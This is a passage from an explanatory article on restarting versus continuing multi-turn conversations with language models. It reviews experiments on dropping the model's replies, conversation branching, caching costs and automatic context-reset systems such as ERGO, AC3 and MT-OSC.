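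A restart also discards the meanings of terms established in the conversation. For example, a user and a model may have come to use "returners" for one group of customers. If the consolidated message uses the word without defining it, the new model has to infer what it means.

### What happened when researchers removed the replies

Assistant omission, which removes the model's replies and keeps the user's messages, gives some idea of how much later turns depend on those replies. The San Diego and Microsoft researchers tried it on four benchmarks that vary in this dependence. In one, the sharded conversations, the user's messages alone specify the task, so the other three are more informative about what a restart throws away.

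In real conversations from WildChat, omission improved the replies to new requests and to messages that commented on the previous reply. It made replies worse when the user carried on without mentioning the earlier reply. A language model compared the replies, so these results depend on its judgments.

A comment often contains enough instruction by itself, which may explain the result for comments. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a storage design and then answered the model's proposal with a numbered list of corrections, including how little data she expected to add each year. A model can write a new design from the original request and that list. But a message like "now write the conclusion" depends on the text the model has already written, because the conclusion has to fit it. A user who restarts could easily overlook this, since the message doesn't mention any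 earlier reply.

The other two benchmarks use simulated users. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with the full history and with the model's replies removed.

| Model | CollabLLM, full history | CollabLLM, replies removed | tau2-bench, full history | tau2-bench, replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 68.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5 | 52.5 | 70.2 | 0 |
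| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 0 |

In CollabLLM, the user starts with an incomplete request for a program or a maths solution, and the user and assistant then exchange ordinary follow-ups. Each score covers 40 problems. Omission gained two problems for gpt-5.4, one for Kimi-K2.6 and none for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are differences too small to mean much. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, omission raised the programming score from 67.5% to 85.0% and left the maths score unchanged, but GPT-5 graded those programs by reading them rather than running them.

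In tau2-bench, the model acts as a telecoms support agent and runs diagnostic checks to solve a customer's problem. When the researchers removed the agent's replies, they also removed the results of its checks. The agent then repeated the same checks until it reached the step limit. It failed all 170 attempts that the researchers scored.

A restart that leaves out the results of the checks would lose the same information but would probably do less damage than these zeros suggest. Omission keeps removing the results throughout the conversation, so the agent can never build on them. After a restart, the agent could run the checks again and keep the results. The danger is greater when the agent has changed something. A new conversation doesn't undo a refund, and an agent with no record of the first refund might issue a second.

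A restart that keeps the tool results avoids most of this loss. When software rebuilt the context and included those results, the three models scored 57.9%, 57.9% and 71.9%. These scores were still 7 to 12 points below those with the full history, although the differences could be due to chance.

A restart may also have had little to fix. One of the researchers read 11 failed attempts in which GPT-5-mini had the full history, and attributed only one to context pollution. In four, the agent never tried the right fix, and in another four it had the right approach but ran out of turns. This is one person's informal reading of a single run, but together with the scores it suggests that continuing is the better default when a task depends on tool results, unless the user can copy those results into the new message.

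### Tasks with little to gain

Some long conversations don't have the problem that a restart solves. In the translation test by Laban and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored about the same when a ten-sentence document was split over five turns (42.1) as when it got the whole document at once (41.7), because each pair of sentences is a separate small task.

The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference version. They acknowledge that it misses nuances across a whole document. The score might hardly change if the model translated the same term in two different ways. Consistent terminology is a reason to keep a translation in one conversation, because the model can then draw on the terms it has already used.

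How hard it is to restart also depends on the kind of conversation. Huang and colleagues read 50 real conversations and found three common kinds. Some users paste in a text and ask questions about it, so they only need to paste the text again. Others ask a series of loosely related questions and have almost nothing to carry over. Restarting is hardest for users who improve one piece of work through repeated feedback, because each version builds on the last. These conversations also seem the most likely to go wrong, since a new requirement can affect the whole answer.

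### Ways to lose less

The most useful thing to carry over is usually the last version of the work the user was happy with, pasted into the consolidated message. That version may be several turns old, since later ones may contain the mistake she is restarting to escape. Some evidence supports carrying over code in particular. Li and colleagues found that scores on programming tasks fell when they blanked out the model's earlier replies.

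The user should take more care with facts, separating what she supplied or checked herself from what only the model has claimed. If the model said that a supplier delivers within five days and nobody confirmed it, she can check the claim, mark it as unconfirmed or leave it out. Leaving it out is safer than marking it, because labels may have little effect. *Position Matters More Than Channel*, for example, found that old reasoning influenced a model about as much when it was labelled as someone else's.

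For other earlier replies, a short note is often enough. Huang and colleagues' one-sentence summaries worked about as well as the full history for most models. A user can write such notes herself, such as "We compared three suppliers and chose the cheapest." If she keeps the old conversation, she can look up anything she forgot.

### Going back to the last good turn

If the chat program lets the user edit an earlier message and continue from there, she doesn't have to rewrite the part that went well.

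ContextBranch, a program library by Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, extends this idea. It saves a copy of the conversation at a chosen point, called a checkpoint, and the user can start several branches from that copy. Each branch contains the shared history and its own later messages, but nothing from the other branches unless the user copies selected messages across. The engineer with the slow program could explore the other programming language in one branch, decide against it, and bring one useful idea about reading files back to the main conversation.

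The researchers tested branching on 30 software scenarios. In each one, a developer spends five or six turns describing a problem, such as a dashboard that takes five to eight seconds to load. The developer then spends nine turns on three unrelated topics, such as a rewrite of the interface in another framework, before asking a last question about the original problem. GPT-4 answered this question once with the whole conversation in context and once without the digressions. GPT-4 also graded both answers from 1 to 10 on five criteria.

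With branching, the average grade rose from 8.46 to 8.67, or 2.5%. Use of the earlier discussion improved most, from 7.37 to 7.87, and focus rose from 8.70 to 9.10. Accuracy barely changed (9.03 and 9.07). Branching improved the answer in 20 scenarios, made no difference in nine and made the answer slightly worse in one. The largest gain was one point, in two scenarios. Branching often made no difference when the last question repeated all the information needed to answer it, as a consolidated message does.

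The researchers also report that branching made the context 58.1% smaller, but this follows from the design, since 18 of the 31 messages were digressions. The gain in quality was measured, but it is only a fifth of a point. They describe it as a medium-to-large effect, with a Cohen's d of 0.73. For paired scores, d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The reported t statistic gives a d of 2.73/√30 ≈ 0.50, so the effect looks closer to medium.

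For someone whose conversation has gone wrong, the experiment's main limitation is that its conversations had only wandered off the subject. The researchers deliberately made the digressions irrelevant, so branching discarded nothing useful. The experiment also used invented scenarios and a single model from early 2024, which graded its own answers. It had no condition in which the developer restarted with a consolidated message. It modestly supports branching before a digression, but it doesn't test whether going back can rescue a conversation after a mistake.

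Shnaidman's deletion test is more relevant to that question, and it supports going back to a point before the wrong assumption first appeared. The user can find that point by searching the transcript for the assumption, which may have appeared long before she noticed the problem.

### A document edited over ten turns

Suppose a user is writing a funding application for a community garden, and the conversation goes wrong at the ninth turn.

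| Turn | What happened | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She pasted in the fund's rules and asked for a two-page application | Carry the rules and the request |
| 2 | The model wrote a first draft | Drop it, because later drafts replaced it |
| 3 | She asked for "growers" instead of "volunteers", because members pay a fee | Carry the term and the reason |
| 4 | The model proposed a greenhouse, and she refused because the lease bans permanent structures | Carry the ban and drop the proposal |
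| 5 | She supplied quotes of £3,100 for a fence and £2,400 for a water tank | Carry both figures |
| 6 | The model added a claim that gardens like this cut local crime by 12% | Drop it, and delete it from the draft |
| 7 | She rewrote the opening paragraph herself | Carry it word for word, as part of the draft |
| 8 | She had the model cut the section on the garden's history, and approved the rest | Carry this draft |
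| 9 | She asked for a shorter version, and the model cut the budget and restored the history | Carry the request and drop the reply |
| 10 | She objected, and the model restored the budget with a greenhouse in it | Drop the reply |

The new message could then read as follows, with the rules and the draft pasted in below it:

> Shorten the funding application below so that it fits on two pages. It is about 150 words too long. Keep the opening paragraph and the budget exactly as they are. The budget is £3,100 for a fence and £2,400 for a water tank, both from written quotes. Call the members "growers", because they pay a fee and are not volunteers. Do not propose permanent structures, because the lease bans them. Do not add a section on the garden's history. The fund's rules come first, followed by the current draft.

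She should paste in the draft from turn 8, even though the one from turn 10 is more recent, and she needs to read it first. The crime figure entered the draft at turn 6, and she approved it with everything else at turn 8. The new model would have no reason to check a figure in her own document.

If her chat program allows it, she could instead edit her ninth message to ask for a shorter version and specify what to keep. That is probably the quickest solution, because the first eight turns went fairly well and she wouldn't have to collect anything. The greenhouse and the crime figure would still be in the context, though, so she would have to ask the model to remove the figure and check that the greenhouse hadn't returned. If the trouble had started with the first draft, she would have to go back to her opening message, and might as well start a new conversation.

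### The cost of reading a long transcript

Continuing a long conversation takes more computation than restarting, because the model processes the whole transcript before each reply. Suppose the transcript is 20,000 tokens long, a consolidated message would be 1,500, and the work needs five more turns either way. Each further user message has 100 tokens and each reply has 400.

If the model reads C tokens before its first new reply and each turn adds g tokens, then over n turns it reads

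nC + g × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. For continuing, C is 20,100 and g is 500, which gives 100,500 + 5,000 = 105,500 tokens. For a restart, C is 1,500, which gives 7,500 + 5,000 = 12,500. Continuing therefore takes about eight times as much reading.

Prompt caching reduces the difference in price. The provider stores its processed version of the text and charges less when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Prices vary, so the table assumes that stored text costs a tenth of the normal rate, that storing it is free, and that everything before the user's newest message is already stored.

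| | Continue | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model reads over five turns | 105,500 | 12,500 |
| Price with caching, in full-price tokens | 11,000 | 2,960 |
| The same, if the old transcript is no longer stored when she resumes | 29,000 | 2,960 |

With caching, continuing costs less than four times as much as restarting. If the user comes back after the provider has deleted the cached text, the first reply is expensive, and continuing costs almost ten times as much.

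Caching also affects the choice between going back to an earlier turn and deleting old replies. Going back leaves the transcript up to that turn unchanged, so the caching discount still applies to it. If a reply near the beginning is deleted, the provider has to process everything after it again at full price.

At an assumed $3 per million tokens, restarting saves about 28 cents without caching and about 2 cents with it. These savings are tiny for one person, since 28 cents is worth 34 seconds to someone whose time is worth $30 an hour. They matter more to a company that runs thousands of conversations. In Huang and colleagues' tests, keeping one-sentence summaries or only the latest exchange used roughly an eighth of the context.

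### The user's own time

None of these experiments timed users. Laban and colleagues advise users to consolidate their requirements and restart, though they call this cumbersome. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari leave tests with working developers to future research.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose writing a consolidated message takes five minutes, and sending it and checking the answer takes one more. If each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, and the user resends the message in a new conversation after each failure, a restart takes 5 + 1/0.8 = 6.25 minutes on average. If each correction in the old conversation takes one minute and works with probability p, continuing takes 1/p minutes on average, which is quicker if p is above 1/6.25, or 16%.

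This favours trying a correction first. But p may be lower than the user thinks, and each failed correction is evidence that it is. If each correction had a 50% chance of working, two in a row would fail only a quarter of the time.

Whether continuing or restarting is quicker also depends on how much material the user has to carry over. If she needs 20 minutes to collect drafts, figures and reasons for the new message, continuing is quicker even when each correction has only a 5% chance of working. In that case, a recap is worth trying before a restart, because the drafts and results are still in context and she only has to write the list of requirements.

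## Software that resets the conversation for the user

To restart, a user has to notice that the conversation has gone wrong, write a message restating all her requirements, and open a new conversation. Software can do all of this for her by sending the model a shorter or cleaner text while she keeps typing in the same window.

The program needs a rule for when to reset the conversation. Researchers and developers have tried resetting it when the model becomes less certain, when a second model finds a mistake, when the history reaches a certain length, and after a fixed number of tasks.

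### Resetting when the model becomes less certain

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, start from the hypothesis that a sudden rise in a model's uncertainty means it is getting lost. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Entropy measures how widely that probability spreads:

Hᵢ = −Σ Pᵢ(v) log Pᵢ(v)

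Here Pᵢ(v) is the probability of token v at position i, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.06 if one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, and 0.69 if two tokens have 50% each. ERGO averages Hᵢ over all the tokens in a reply to get H̄, and it resets at turn t if

H̄(t) − H̄(t−1) > τ

The threshold τ differs between models. Khalid and colleagues ran each model on about 80 examples from the maths task and recorded how much its entropy rose between turns. They then set τ at the percentile of those rises that matched the model's aptitude at maths. GPT-4.1 has an aptitude of about 90%, so its τ is the 90th percentile, or 0.2. For Llama 3.1 8B, τ is roughly the 65th percentile, or 0.03, so it resets much more readily. Each model kept the same threshold for every task.

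When the threshold is crossed, the model rewrites the user's messages so far into one prompt. A new instance of the model answers that prompt with nothing else in context, and the conversation continues from there. This is a restart with a consolidated message, except that the model writes the message and nobody checks it.

Khalid and colleagues tested five models on five of the sharded tasks, leaving out summaries. They report that, compared with SHARDED, ERGO raised average performance by 56.6% and aptitude by 24.7%, and cut unreliability by 35.3% (36.3% in their conclusion). The 56.6% appears to be an average of relative gains. The average score rose from 43.4 to 66.6 points, close to the 69.4 that the models scored with all the shards in one message.

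These gains look too large for the number of resets. The table shows each model's average score across the five tasks and an estimated number of resets, based on the published rates and about six shards per conversation.

| Model | SHARDED | ERGO | Gain in points | Resets per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 50.9 | 22 | 120 |
| Phi-4 | 36.4 | 59.2 | 23 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 | 71.8 | 28 | 21 |
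| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 77.0 | 21 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 74.1 | 23 | 12 |

An ERGO conversation without a reset is an ordinary SHARDED conversation. If only 12 in 100 of GPT-4o's conversations had a reset, resets could have added at most 12 points, about half the reported gain. This estimate is rough because the published rates are averages over tasks, and the resets may have been concentrated in some tasks. Still, the gain is about the same whether a model reset 12 times or 120.

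The most likely explanation is the baseline, because Khalid and colleagues took their SHARDED scores from Laban and colleagues instead of running the condition again. Any other difference between the two experiments therefore counts as a gain for ERGO. Khalid and colleagues also ran each instruction three times, while Laban and colleagues ran it ten times. If a model solves an instruction half the time, three runs will all agree in 25% of cases, and ten runs in about 0.2%. Fewer runs therefore make a model look more consistent, which could account for much of the drop in unreliability. Fewer runs also tend to lower measured aptitude, so they can't explain the gain in aptitude.

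In a smaller test that is fairer to the method, Khalid and colleagues compared ERGO with resets at random moments and with a fixed schedule of resets after every five shards, using Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions per task. On database queries, ERGO gained 40.0 points over SHARDED and the fixed schedule gained 26.1, but ERGO reset 96 times and the schedule only 44, so the extra resets may explain ERGO's larger gain. On actions, ERGO gained 12.5 points with 41 resets, while the schedule gained 8.5 and random resets 4.5, both with more resets than ERGO. The actions result is some evidence that rises in entropy are better moments to reset, although four points on 50 questions is a small lead. Lowering τ to zero, which triggers a reset at any rise in entropy, did as well as the chosen threshold on some tasks and worse on others.

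Entropy also can't catch every error, because a model can be wrong without being uncertain. Llama could have invented the croissant with low entropy in every reply, and ERGO would then not have reset the conversation. OpenAI's interface also gave the researchers only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which they say made the entropy estimates less reliable, especially for short answers.

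Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that ERGO consolidates only the user's messages, so it may discard critical context when the model's replies introduced names or reasoning steps. Their tests couldn't show this loss because the user supplies everything the task needs in a sharded conversation.

### Checking the replies against the user's requirements

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* replaces the uncertainty measure with a second model, the analyser, which reads the conversation before each reply. The system, AC3 (Agentic Conversation Context Curation), works in three steps, which the pastry conversation can illustrate.

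1. The analyser receives only the user's messages and the system prompt, and lists what the user wants. Here, that is the total calories in 200 mini rolls and 300 mini muffins, with the calorie figures she gave. The earlier replies stay hidden at this step because an analyser that sees them tends to adopt their mistakes.
2. The analyser receives that list together with the whole conversation, and sorts the assistant's work into what fits the list and what conflicts with it. The 40,000 calories for the rolls and the 45,000 for the muffins fit. The croissant does not, and neither does a final answer that omits the rolls.
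3. The software edits the context in one of three ways. Augment appends the analysis to the old conversation. Reset replaces the conversation with a fixed template that holds the requirements, the work that passed the check and the user's latest message. Rewrite has a model compose the replacement freely.

Augment removes nothing, so it runs on every turn after a short warm-up. Reset and Rewrite run only if the second step finds a problem. The default version, Gated Reset, also skips the first one or two user turns and stops after three resets per conversation.

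The most useful results come from two full sets of problems not selected for difficulty. On 107 database problems, Reset raised gpt-5.4-mini's score from 56.1% to 75.7%, a net gain of 21 problems. This recovered about half of the loss caused by spreading the request across messages, while joining the user's messages recovered a fifth and assistant omission a third. On 100 code problems, Reset raised the score from 83.0% to 92.0%. Both gains are statistically significant. Gated Reset gained 17.8 points on the database set with 41% of the model calls Reset needed, so most of the benefit doesn't require an edit at every turn.

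Resets also make some answers worse. On a larger collection of difficult problems, the researchers compared 1,668 pairs of answers, one written with the full history and one after a reset. The reset answer was better in 350 pairs and worse in 93. An earlier model had often failed these problems, so there were fewer right answers for a reset to make worse than there would be in everyday use.

The gain on maths is doubtful because the analyser often solves the problem itself, so the method may amount to asking a second model for the answer. In the pastry example, a list of correct work that contains 40,000 and 45,000 leaves only an addition to do. When the maths analysis did not contain the answer, Reset scored 2.6 points lower than the full history, a difference well within chance. Code and database analyses contained the answer in at most 1% of cases, and excluding those cases left gains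 of 30.2 points on the difficult code problems and 26.0 points on the difficult database problems.

### Tool use and real conversations

AC3 did not help on tau2-bench, the simulated telecoms support desk. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs of 19 tasks.

| Model | Full history | Augment | Gated Reset | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 68.4 | 47.4 | 57.9 | 47.4 |
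| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.9 | 57.9 | 71.9 | 66.7 |

Augment lowered each model's score by about 20 points, which is surprising because it deletes nothing. Lost tool results therefore can't be the reason. The added analysis may have misled or distracted the agent. The researchers found a fault in their software that pasted badly formatted text into the agent's instructions on 53% of the analyser's calls, but fixing it raised one score by only 2.3 points. Scores on the benchmark are also erratic. In an earlier single run, gpt-5.4 completed 84.2% of tasks with Augment, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

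The results on real conversations from WildChat look much better at first. When GPT-5-mini wrote the replies, a judge model preferred those written after a Gated Reset to those written with the full history in 83.8% of comparisons, and to those written under assistant omission in 86.1%. Across the other models and versions of AC3, the published rates range from 71.6% to 91.5%.

GPT-5-mini judged all of these comparisons and was also the analyser, so it may have favoured replies that followed its own reading of what the user wanted. The San Diego and Microsoft researchers also tried other judges, with conflicting results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with GPT-5-mini on 87.5% of 160 pairs. But on 51 pairs of replies by DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini preferred Reset to omission, while GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7 all preferred omission. When GPT-5 both wrote and judged the replies, neither Reset nor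 Rewrite beat the full history. The researchers conclude that only human judges could settle the question, and that until they do, the win rates mainly show which replies GPT-5-mini prefers.

### An alarm that almost always sounds

AC3 is meant to reset only when something has gone wrong, but on sharded conversations the analyser reported a problem on 94% to 99% of the turns it analysed. Many of those conversations did contain mistakes, because the researchers had mostly chosen difficult ones. Even so, reporting a problem almost every time does little to show which conversations have gone wrong. For example, if 40% of conversations have gone wrong and the analyser flags 97% of all conversations, only 41% of its flags are correct (0.40 / 0.97), even if it never misses a bad one.

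The analyser was somewhat more selective in real conversations, where Gated Reset acted on 72.3% of turns. It acted on 78.6% of turns in which the user commented on the last reply and 62.7% of turns in which the user carried on without mentioning it. Assistant omission had made replies worse on this second kind of turn.

To test detection directly, the researchers planted one false and one true statement in the assistant's replies in each of 145 conversations. In the 126 conversations where they could measure the outcome, Reset removed the false statement 97.6% of the time, and the analyser named it as a problem 78.6% of the time. Deleting every reply would have removed the false statement 100% of the time, so a high removal rate is weak evidence of detection. Keeping the good text is harder, and Reset did no better than chance at it.

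It did no better with text the models had written naturally. Of the 66 passages the researchers could follow through the edit, Reset kept five and Rewrite kept none. Both removed all seven passages that had lowered accuracy, but neither kept any that had raised it. The researchers accept that AC3's benefit comes from rebuilding the request from the user's messages rather than from picking out the bad parts of the replies.

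This explains how AC3 can do well on sharded tasks with such a poor alarm. When the user's messages contain everything, an unnecessary reset does little harm, and the rebuilt request is usually clearer than the scattered one. A good alarm matters more when the replies contain drafts or tool results, and AC3's results are mixed at best in those cases.

None of these systems waits for the user to complain, although a program could easily use a repeated correction as its trigger.

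### Condensing the history in the background

*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) condenses old turns instead of discarding them. It does not check for mistakes. After four turns, a model condenses them into one short exchange containing what the user said and a summary of the assistant's replies. This happens during the user's fifth turn, so she doesn't have to wait. From the sixth turn on, the assistant receives the condensed exchange, the fifth turn in full and her new message. After the seventh turn, the software condenses everything again and uses the new version from the ninth.

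Three worked examples in the prompt show the condensing model what to keep word for word, what to merge and what to drop. To avoid losing a lot of content, a simple rule also blocks condensing when the user has supplied more than 1,000 tokens over the four turns and the assistant's replies share more than 20% of their new vocabulary. Without this rule, scores fell from 0.18 to 0.09 on table captions and from 0.13 to 0.08 on summaries of many documents.

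Singh and colleagues at Oracle tested the method on ten sets of conversations with up to 12 user turns. Scores rose on four sharded tasks, most of all on actions, where they went from 81.1% to 86.8%, a gain equivalent to about three conversations. Scores stayed the same on three sets and fell on the other three. The overall change was not statistically significant (p = 0.118).

Ratings fell most on a task in which the user supplies a document and then asks ten questions about it. The average dropped from 8.61 to 7.9 out of 10, probably because the condensed version left out details needed to answer later questions.

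The saving in text is much clearer. In conversations of six or more turns, the history shrank by about 45% on average, and by up to 72% in ten-turn conversations. Singh and colleagues estimate that cutting a 4,000-token history by the average amount would make each reply start just over a second sooner. Condensing the history also uses tokens, but the total is still lower as a conversation grows.

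The San Diego and Microsoft researchers rebuilt MT-OSC from its published description and ran it on their 107 database problems. The score was 60.7% with MT-OSC and 56.1% with the unedited history, a difference that could easily be chance. MT-OSC edited only six of the conversations, because the rest ended before the condensed text came into use, and almost all of the gain came from conversations it had not edited. When the researchers made it condense after two turns instead of four, the score fell to 47.7%.

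This result is weak evidence about long conversations, because the method first acts on the sixth turn and so had almost no chance to act. It does show that a length trigger comes too late for mistakes made in the first two or three turns. The rebuilt version also used a different condensing model, so the original might score differently from 47.7%.

Other tests by Singh and colleagues suggest that condensing helps more when a conversation strays from the task. They inserted one or two turns that were related to the topic but irrelevant to the task. Ordinary scores fell by about 8%, and MT-OSC's advantage grew from about four points to as much as seven. These conversations were still short, so neither group has tested the method on the 50-turn exchanges where the savings would be greatest.

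### A fresh session after every few tasks

The simplest design needs no detector. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes building Palabrita, a word-guessing game for Android phones. A small language model on the phone wrote the puzzles, each with a secret word and a few hints, in batches of five or ten. The hints started to become repetitive and less relevant after about three puzzles in one session with Qwen3 0.6B, and after five to seven with the larger Gemma 4 E2B.

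Oliveira therefore had the program open a new session after every three puzzles, and later after every five. The longer interval was meant to save setup time, not to improve quality. With three puzzles per session, a batch of five needed a second session for only two puzzles, and a batch of ten needed a fourth for only one. With five per session, Qwen3's hints had probably started to decline by the last puzzle or two of each session.

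Each new session also lost the feedback on the model's earlier mistakes. When a puzzle failed a check, the program sent the model the reason, for example that its word had seven letters instead of the required five. Oliveira found that this worked significantly better than repeating the request, but after a rotation the model could make the same kind of mistake again.

The program recovered part of this loss by keeping its own list of rejected words and adding it to later prompts, but a new session still lacked the reasons those words had failed. Oliveira judged that the fresh start was worth the loss. This judgement rests on about 15 sessions of manual testing during a five-day project, with no controlled comparison.

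Rotation suits this work because the puzzles are independent, and the program can supply the standing instructions and list of used words that each new one needs. The same schedule would be harmful during work on a funding application, where the sixth request depends on the first five. By the end of the project, Palabrita took its words from a prepared list and asked the model only for three hints, so each puzzle needed one request and no conversation.

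### The designs compared

| Design | Trigger | Text it keeps | Extra model calls | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERGO | Entropy rises by more than τ between replies | A rewrite of the user's messages and the answer to it | Two per reset | Can miss confident mistakes; drops drafts and results; rewriting can change details |
| AC3 with Reset | The analyser finds a problem in earlier replies | The requirements, work that passed the check and the latest message | Two per analysed turn | Finds a problem almost every time; keeps little useful text; no gain with tools |
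| MT-OSC | Four turns have built up | A condensed exchange and the most recent turns | One per condensation, in the background | Acts too late for early mistakes; can lose details from documents |
| Scheduled rotation | A fixed number of tasks | Standing instructions and whatever the program stores | None | Forgets corrections; takes no account of whether anything is wrong |

AC3's Rewrite needs a third call when it edits the context. In a ten-turn conversation, AC3 could make around 20 extra calls, while MT-OSC would make two or three. AC3's calls also come before the reply, so the user has to wait for them.

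The right choice depends on what the program is for. A tool that turns a user's description into a database query can reset often, and the best evidence for this comes from AC3. A general chat program has to handle long documents and changes of subject. MT-OSC is closer to that use, although its benefit so far is in cost and speed. For batches of unrelated jobs, rotation is enough. An agent that issues refunds or changes account settings should keep its full history unless the developer has tested a reset on that job.

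ERGO's main attraction is that it makes no extra calls until it resets. Khalid and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary conversation on the same questions, so a developer should do that before adopting it.

### Whether to tell the user

Singh and colleagues say MT-OSC has the advantage of running in the background without requiring anything from the user. None of these projects tested whether people do better when they know a reset has happened, so the arguments are based on how the systems work.

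The main argument for telling the user about a reset is that her screen no longer matches what the model reads. She can still scroll up to the three options it offered, and she may reply "use the second one" after that text has been removed from the context. If she doesn't know about the reset, the model's answer will look careless, and she won't know that pasting the option back in would fix it. The model may also read text that she can't see. In the WildChat tests, AC3's Reset inserted a short acknowledgement in the assistant's name that would not have appeared in the user's transcript.

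The user is also the best person to check the new request. If a rewrite turns "at most 200 words" into "about 200 words", only she knows that the limit was strict. She can read the analyser's short list of requirements in a few seconds and catch errors that she would otherwise discover only in a wrong answer.

However, users would soon stop reading the notices if one appeared at every reset. An analyser that objects to nearly every turn would trigger one after almost every message. The interruptions would also take away some of the convenience that makes automatic resets worth having.

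A reasonable compromise is to notify the user when the software removes text, but not when it only adds some. The notice can be one line, such as "Continuing from a summary of your requests", that opens an editable list. It also has a button to restore the full history, since a reset sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. None of this applies to Palabrita, whose players see only the finished hints, not the conversation that produced them.
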